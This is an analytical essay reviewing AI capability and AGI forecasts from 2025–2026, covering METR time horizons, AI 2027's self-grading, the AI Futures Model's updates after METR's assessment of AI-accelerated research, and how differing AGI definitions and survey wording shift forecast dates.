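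The November results put AI further ahead. The working-week horizon that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra implies an 80% horizon of about four hours, if the ratio between the two horizons is the same as for Claude Opus 4.6. All three of LEAP's medians would be too low with a month of the year left. Naam's estimate for September, 26.7 hours, would make them far too low. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine.

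### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 also take a middle position between two trends. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure a little because recent progress might be faster than that.

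Going from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025 to 24 hours implies a doubling time of 5.7 months. That is about midway between METR's estimates of seven months for the long run and 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. Doubling every 131 days would have given about 41 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February, and on 5 March Cotra replaced the forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours. That guess may be too high. A horizon of 40 hours in September is at the top of the January range but less than half the March guess. Even if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from then, it would reach only about 80 hours by the end of December. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks in November, but it illustrates the risk of responding to one surprise by assuming the next will be just as large.

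Cotra gave the higher figure partly because people can split a month-long software project into pieces much more easily than a one-hour bug fix. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage projects of almost any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubted that this would work fully, because somebody still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

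In the post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development during 2026, with no people needed for ideas or execution. She thought this much more likely within three to five years.

### AI 2027, which expected too much

The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI progress through 2027 in detail and includes many checkable numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work by comparing each quantity's actual rate of progress with the rate in the scenario. A pace of 100% means that progress matched the scenario, and 50% means that it took twice as long.

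In February 2026, they put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that to about 75% as more data came in. A milestone that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive 13 months late at the 65% pace and eight months late at the 75% pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got an overall figure of 58–66% by grouping the predictions into categories. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this method a worse guide.

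The scenario's accuracy varied widely between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, which was probably another forecast above the highest score achievable on the test.

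Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was at 104% of the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace in the project's originally published graph, which contained an error.

As Todd notes, AI 2027 described the future its authors considered most likely, which they placed earlier than their median estimate. Progress should usually be slower than such a forecast, so 75% of the predicted pace is a rather good result. It is better than LEAP's record on FrontierMath, where AI passed an optimistic panelist's forecast for the end of 2026 a year early.

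General panels of experts and superforecasters have mostly predicted slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, while AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress. The AI Digest group's forecasts fell in between and were the most accurate. The groups differed mainly in how much weight they gave to the recent, faster trend. Superforecasters seem to have learned from their errors. In 2022 they were more pessimistic than the experts about all four AI results, but in 2026 they gave earlier dates than the experts for both eight-hour tasks and AGI.

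### Forecasts about use and money

Predictions about how much people will use AI have been both too high and too low. The AI Digest group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that an up-to-date figure would have raised the forecast to at most $19.2 billion, closing less than a quarter of the gap. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion together by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

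LEAP also asked what share of US work hours people would spend with help from generative AI, as measured by a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study or a similar one. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027* reports expert forecasts of 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. According to Todd, the actual figure for the end of 2025 was 5.7%.

Claims that AI would soon replace workers have done much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions, and by September only one of the five it had settled was correct. The correct one was about a test, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are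 likely to be extreme, so its 20% success rate doesn't measure how accurate careful forecasters are. Todd and most of the panel correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

High or fast-growing AI revenue is evidence that AI is useful, but only weak evidence that it matches an ordinary expert. Companies will buy a tool that saves their staff an hour a day even if it fails at most of their work.

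The size of a forecast's error can also depend on whether it is checked against tests or actual work. AI 2027's time horizons have held up fairly well against METR's measurements, but Naam calculates that they are 111 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks, and 114 times as long as Google's. AI 2027 was predicting performance on METR-style coding tasks, so this gap doesn't count as a failed prediction. But a reader who took those horizons as a forecast about office work would have been badly misled.

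### From one-year scores to distant dates

A 12-month forecast mostly tests whether the forecaster has judged the current pace of AI progress correctly. A forecast decades ahead also depends on how long that pace will last and how much ability the job requires, and a year of results reveals little about either.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains how this can happen by comparing Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, with Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what those scores mean for real work, so both could predict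 next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

A good record doesn't guarantee that a forecaster's next short-range forecast will be accurate either. Cotra came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, but the January predictions held up for only seven weeks.

Mathematics is probably the most extreme example of a long-range forecast being wrong. The LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original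 discoveries. He misjudged how far skill on tests carries over to research, an error that would not have shown up in any forecast of test scores.

Short-range results are more useful when a long-range date depends on the same measure. Suppose AI did reach an 80% horizon of four hours in September 2026. One more doubling would bring it to eight hours. That would happen in mid-2029 if the doubling time were the 34 months implied by the experts' answers, in April 2027 if it were seven months, and around the end of 2026 if it were 3.6 months. The new measurement gives forecasters a better starting point, but most of their disagreement is about speed, and the next few measurements will show which doubling time is right.

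Forecasts of AGI dates can't be checked this way yet, but we can look at how forecasters revise them. People who know that they will keep moving a date earlier should move it now, so a long series of revisions in one direction suggests that they are reacting too slowly. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2020 to about 2031 in February 2026, but almost all of that change happened in a single year. The median was still 2057 in mid-2022, and by July 2023 it was October 2031. It has stayed within about two years of that date since, and the median for the easier question has moved slightly later, from 2026 to 2027. This history gives no good reason to expect the next revision to move the date earlier.

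More questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The experts will score much better if Bostrom affirms it, but the scores will barely differ if he doesn't, because both groups thought it unlikely.

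## Models that derive dates from the causes of AI progress

AI improves because companies buy more chips, find better algorithms and hire more researchers. Forecasters who extend a trend line through test scores or time horizons assume that these inputs will keep growing as they have. Some forecasters instead model the inputs and work out how fast AI would improve if the inputs grew faster or slower.

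According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI progress could fall below its current trend if companies run short of money, energy or chips, and could rise above it if AI speeds up AI research. An exponential fitted to METR's time horizons can't capture either effect.

### Past ability and the difficulty of a task

Some tasks have no trend to extrapolate because AI can't yet do them at all. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) prefers to reason about these tasks from how hard they are to learn, meaning how much computing power, data and feedback a system would need. For tasks AI already does at some minimal level, Erdil argues that extrapolation is often more reliable.

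People who based forecasts on what AI could do at the time have often missed what came next. In a 2013 study of which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could write procedures for every contingency. Deep learning proved them wrong over the next decade. The AI researcher Andrew Ng left programming and mathematics out of his 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do.

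Erdil uses the human brain to judge how hard the problem is. A brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, and leading AI systems passed that amount in training in about 2023, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and Erdil estimates that AI developers have used no more than about 10³⁰ so far. These figures are 15 powers of ten apart. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 and give a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm. Erdil halves this for doubts about the method, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

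The 20% depends heavily on the upper limit, and lowering that limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10³⁸ raises the result to 38%. Erdil's reasoning is more useful for guessing the order in which AI will master different tasks. People evolved very efficient algorithms for seeing and moving but not for science, so AI should match scientists' reasoning before it matches ordinary perception. This is consistent with agents that can handle long programming tasks but struggle to operate a website by looking at the screen.

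### Effective compute

Models of AI's inputs usually track *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives 13.5-fold.

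An error in one input can shift the forecast date by years. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough effective compute to train a system comparable to the human brain, and got a median of 2050. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, a millionfold increase in effective compute takes nine years at her assumed rate of algorithmic progress and less than six at the actual rate.

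### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, based its December 2025 model on METR's time horizons instead of a comparison with the brain. The model assumes a horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding and estimates the effective compute needed to reach it. It then simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI's own work increase effective compute over time, and repeats the simulation with many different parameter values.

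| Milestone | What the AI can do | The people it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All the coding at a leading AI company | The company's entire staff of software engineers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All AI research | The best human AI researchers, working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts |

The project defines the Automated Coder as the level of AI at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

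None of the milestones compares AI with an ordinary expert. An AI that can replace every engineer at a leading company has to do the work of the best ones, so AI would probably match an ordinary programmer earlier. It should likewise match ordinary accountants before it beats the top experts in every field. If the model is right, AI should therefore match ordinary experts no later than the model's dates.

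Between the first two milestones, the model relies on *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but its supply of chips still limits how many it can run. Better taste lets the company make more progress with each experiment.

After AI takes over the research, better AI produces better algorithms, which produce better AI. Meanwhile, new ideas become harder to find. If AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If it doesn't, the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips. The project's simulations produced both outcomes.

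The modellers say that only some of the parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The project's earlier model gave a median date of 2027 or 2028 for full coding automation, and the December model gave 2032. Most of that change came from modelling AI's contribution to research differently, not from new evidence about AI. The modellers argue that a model at least makes their guesses explicit, so readers can substitute their own.

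### From time horizons to measured speed-ups

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) still used time horizons as the anchor. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder needed an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months.

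These two changes move the expected arrival of an Automated Coder from autumn 2031 to autumn 2029 on a plain exponential that starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 71 minutes in February and counts a year as 2,000 working hours. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both of his dates are earlier than those from the plain exponential because the model allows growth to speed up.

By August, the authors had a method they liked better. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how much the trend will steepen, and their answers lead to vastly different dates. The new anchor is coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple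 version of the method assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

**time to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))**

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. With these values, reaching the required uplift takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows of the table change one value at a time.

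| Values used | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The required uplift makes the least difference, which supports the stated reason for changing the anchor. The present uplift makes the most, and estimates of it vary widely. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4. A METR experiment with software developers found 1.04 to 1.2, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes these results as unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

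The forecasters also tried AI companies' revenue as an anchor, and all three methods gave similar dates. They found this somewhat encouraging, but it is weak confirmation because the same people chose the values for each method. Their overall forecasts still differed by years. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

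### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research came on 5 November, after METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

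The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Including unreleased models also affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate.

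METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the speed-up from AI is about 1.7. Using the figure of 1.4 instead of 1.9, it would be about 1.3.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra (2026), who did not see the full version, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree on the percentage.

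To double the pace of overall progress, researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two. At Epoch AI's rates, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, so doubling the pace means growth of about 115-fold a year. If training compute still grows 3.6-fold, algorithms have to improve 32-fold a year instead of threefold, which is just over three times the old pace on a log scale. Cotra makes a similar calculation and gets two to three times.

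Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so she squares the range of two to three, which gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

### The forecast of 10 November

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, able to automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

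The authors compared several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration from automation |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration from automation |
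| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI helped a year earlier |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) | Relies on runs the model had rated very unlikely |

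Most of these six dates fall within a year of one another, but they are not independent. Several use the same information about Anthropic, so an error in it would shift them together. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that Google DeepMind's public models caught up with the leaders that autumn, although the company's own data on research automation suggested much less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. This would be surprising if AI assistance already determined which company was ahead.

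### Whether researchers are really working ten times faster

The evidence for very large speed-ups comes mostly from staff surveys and polls. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey provided little evidence because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. The later figure of 12 came from informal polls in which staff replied with emoji.

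People may also mean different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings, and considers a gain that large very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

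Tadepalli tests the reports by asking what a company would give up to keep its best models. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing those models. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to have the best models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 and an increase in overall progress of 10–12%. The calculation leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may benefit less than Anthropic, but the estimate is still hard to reconcile with a factor of ten.

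Tadepalli also thinks computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 24% faster with no extra help from AI, which is roughly a quarter of the increase METR measured.

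The AI Futures Project accepts that self-reports may be too high. In August, Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2, although Anthropic's survey gave 4. He argued correctly that exaggeration distorts the doubling time only if it grows, but even a constant exaggeration makes the starting point too high and the date too early. The project's better defence is that its November forecast relied most on METR's assessment, which derived its figure of 1.9 from test scores.

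Experiments could replace much of this guesswork. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The study compared a newer model with an older one on a single task that a computer can score, so it is weak evidence about research as a whole. Repeating it on more varied tasks would give the forecasting model a much firmer input than a poll.

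### A prediction the model missed

An AI Futures Project author discussing the December model with readers was eager to compare its predictions with real data on how much AI was speeding up research. The model did badly when tested against METR's assessment. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

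Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The miss would be much smaller if AI's true contribution were 1.3. But if it was 1.7, as the project accepts, something in the model was wrong.

Lifland and colleagues accept this. They considered changes to the parameters and the structure, but could not reach strong conclusions about the cause. In the meantime, they kept the model and discarded the simulations that didn't match 1.7. This works if the structure is sound and the usual parameter values were off, but if the structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may have matched METR's figure for the wrong reasons. The predicted date is also unstable, since it moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

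The surviving simulations also imply, in the median case, that AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That would mean AI had matched someone close to an ordinary expert in work where success is hard to verify. Yet Newsroom America reported in November that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This is a reason to doubt the February 2027 date, although METR tested public models and Anthropic's internal ones may be better. The simple extrapolations, which give dates later in 2027, don't require AI to have made this much progress already.

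*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. This estimate seems reasonable because so much depends on one company's redacted data.

The forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI has less support, because METR studied only AI research. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slower progress often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think a lack of data from other fields will hold it back in those fields. The AI Futures Project describes its step from research ability to general ability as very rough. For a forecast about ordinary lawyers or accountants, that step matters more than the date when AI automates its own development.

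## Why expert-level and general-intelligence dates are hard to compare

A forecast that AI will match ordinary accountants covers one family of tasks, and usually refers to average performance across them. A forecast of AGI usually covers nearly every kind of mental work, so its date depends on whichever kind AI learns last. The AI Futures Project's last step was so rough because it was an attempt to derive a date for everything else from a date for AI research.

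### The average and the slowest task family

Suppose a forecaster divides office work into 20 task families and scores an AI on each, with ordinary professionals at 100. An AI that scores 110 on 19 families and zero on the other averages 104.5, which is above the professionals. It would still fail a standard that requires parity in all 20 families, however much it improved on the 19.

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose each family has a 90% chance of reaching parity by a certain year. If the families are independent, the chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all or none reach parity by then, the chance is 90%. With normally distributed dates and a correlation of 0.5 between any two families, it is about 48%.

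The effect is just as large in years. Suppose every family has a central crossing date of the start of 2030, with a standard deviation of three years. The average crossing date is then also the start of 2030. But if the families are independent, the last of 20 to cross doesn't reach an even chance of having done so until mid-2035. With a correlation of 0.5, it reaches an even chance around the end of 2033.

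All of this assumes the families are equally likely to reach parity. If 19 of them each have a 95% chance and one has a 30% chance, the chance that all 20 reach it can't be higher than 30%, however strongly they are correlated.

Krakauer tentatively finds that AI models' scores on different tests have become less closely correlated, which suggests that the families won't be perfectly correlated. But the calculation above needs correlations between dates, not scores. Two abilities can improve at exactly the same rate and still reach the human level ten years apart if one started much lower.

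A forecast's date can depend heavily on whether it includes the last few tasks. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time and 60% in ten years. Respondents saw an even chance of AI doing 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. They therefore expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as getting from the 2018 level to 90%. Defining "nearly all" tasks as 99% instead of 90% would have moved the forecast from 2043 to 2068 without any change in beliefs about AI.

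### What different definitions of AGI require

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It doesn't specify whether "most" means most tasks, most working hours or most wages, or which humans the systems have to outperform. An AI that did 60% of office work better than the people now doing it might qualify, even if it did the other 40% very badly.

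Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the well-known definitions, this is probably the closest to matching ordinary experts, since it requires only typical ability and covers most professions rather than all. Respondents gave even odds of reaching it by some time between 2040 and 2050.

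*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities. These include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and the ability to store new long-term memories. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and AGI requires 100%.

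GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57%. A straight line through those totals reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, and their scores for speed and for retrieving memories didn't change either, so a straight line through any of those three never reaches full marks. Two models are far too few for a real projection, but the example shows how an average can produce a date even when some of the required abilities aren't improving.

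Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, likewise concludes that the models Hendrycks's team tested fail because the definition requires parity across the full profile. It also points out that the weights were a choice, even though the psychological theory was not designed with AI in mind.

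AI can sometimes work around a missing ability. For example, a model with no lasting memory can keep a whole project in its context window as it works. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions", and expected this one to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That now looks too pessimistic for programming, because GPT-6 Astra can finish METR tasks that take a person about a week. But those tasks are self-contained, whereas an accountant has to remember what a client said last spring. With a good enough workaround, AI could match experts in a task family long before it met a definition of AGI that tests the missing ability directly.

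Depending on the definition, AGI could also arrive before AI matches ordinary experts. Hendrycks and colleagues test knowledge that most well-educated people have, such as the net force on an object moving at constant velocity, and deliberately leave out specialised professional know-how. An AI could therefore score 100% without being able to prepare a company's tax return. LEAP's definition rules this out because it covers accounting along with every other mainly non-physical occupation. Of the two AGI dates, only LEAP's is a reasonable latest date for matching ordinary accountants.

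| Definition | Work covered | Human standard | Physical work | Cost and adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, with no further detail | Not stated | Neither stated |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human | Not stated | Neither stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains, with full marks in each | A well-educated adult | Excluded | Neither needed |
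| Metaculus's AGI question | Several set tests, which one system must pass | Varies by test | Included (assembling a model car) | Neither needed |
| LEAP's AGI question | At least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Excluded | On sale, at up to five times the cost of human labour |

Two forecasts could differ by years just because one definition includes physical work and the other doesn't. An AI that did every office job perfectly would not meet Metaculus's definition if it couldn't control a robot. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks.

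Adoption is even harder to predict, because it depends on customers, managers and regulators as well as on AI. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. Conversely, an AI with every human ability might earn little for years if the law kept it out of medicine and finance.

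LEAP's experts gave dates 20 years apart for eight-hour software tasks and for AGI. Either date could appear in a headline as the experts' date for human-level AI.

### Two survey questions with answers 69 years apart

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In the survey, conducted in autumn 2023, they asked about human-level AI in two ways and put each question to a different group.

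One group of 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues called this high-level machine intelligence, the term Müller and Bostrom had used for a much lower bar. The other group, of 774, estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

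The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but an even chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. That order is wrong, or at best very odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Chance can't explain the gap, because it appeared each time the researchers ran the survey:

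| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported a forecast of 122 years for full automation.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap, but they suggest several possible causes. The question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. Some people may have expected wars or other disasters to delay automation. This would explain most of the gap only if they thought such disruption very likely.

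People may also have thought of physical labour when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", though the survey provides some evidence against this. Before answering, each person in the second group named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare, which includes plenty of physical work, with 56. Management and the arts completed the top five. Some people may instead have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined how long society would take to actually automate every job.

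The order of the questions seems the most promising explanation. People in the second group had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, then picked a job they thought would be automated last, so the slowest case was fresh in their minds. Someone asked about "every task" might instead picture a generally capable machine and not look for exceptions.

Another answer from the survey suggests that people read "every task" loosely. Respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, in 2050. That is three years after the date given for machines doing every task better than people, even though solving such a problem is itself a task. The two dates came from different samples of researchers, but a group that took "every" literally should not have produced this order. Grace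 and colleagues could test this explanation by having people name the hardest tasks before asking them about tasks.

The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave a year for a fixed probability, and half gave a probability for a fixed year. For machines doing every task, the first format led to a forecast of a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second to a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

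Later writers have made the comparison harder by mixing up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap but describes the question about tasks using Müller and Bostrom's wording, "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". With that wording the gap looks natural, because AI should match typical workers in most professions well before it automates all labour. The gap is hard to explain because the actual questions were nearly equivalent.

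All of these dates are old. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* also listed a 2024 survey whose results were still to come. LEAP's answers from spring 2026 are more recent, but they can't be added to the table because LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers and its definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

### What AI's uneven abilities do to the two kinds of date

The forecast for mathematics was far too late. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in autumn 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Hundreds of other significant results have followed, some on problems that leading mathematicians had worked on for decades.

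A forecaster who expected research mathematics to be among the last kinds of task AI mastered would have good reason to move an AGI date much earlier once AI mastered it. But under most definitions, AGI depends on the work that AI still does badly. Models can prove a theorem that someone else has stated, but the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. METR's judgment tasks support a similar conclusion.

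Margondai and colleagues list other human advantages, including learning from few examples and knowing when one is likely to be wrong. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Much of the researchers' evidence comes from 2023 to 2025, and they acknowledge that several of these gaps have been shrinking.

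Learning on the job may well be the slowest ability to develop. It was GPT-5's clearest failure in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, and Patel still considered it a problem in late November 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

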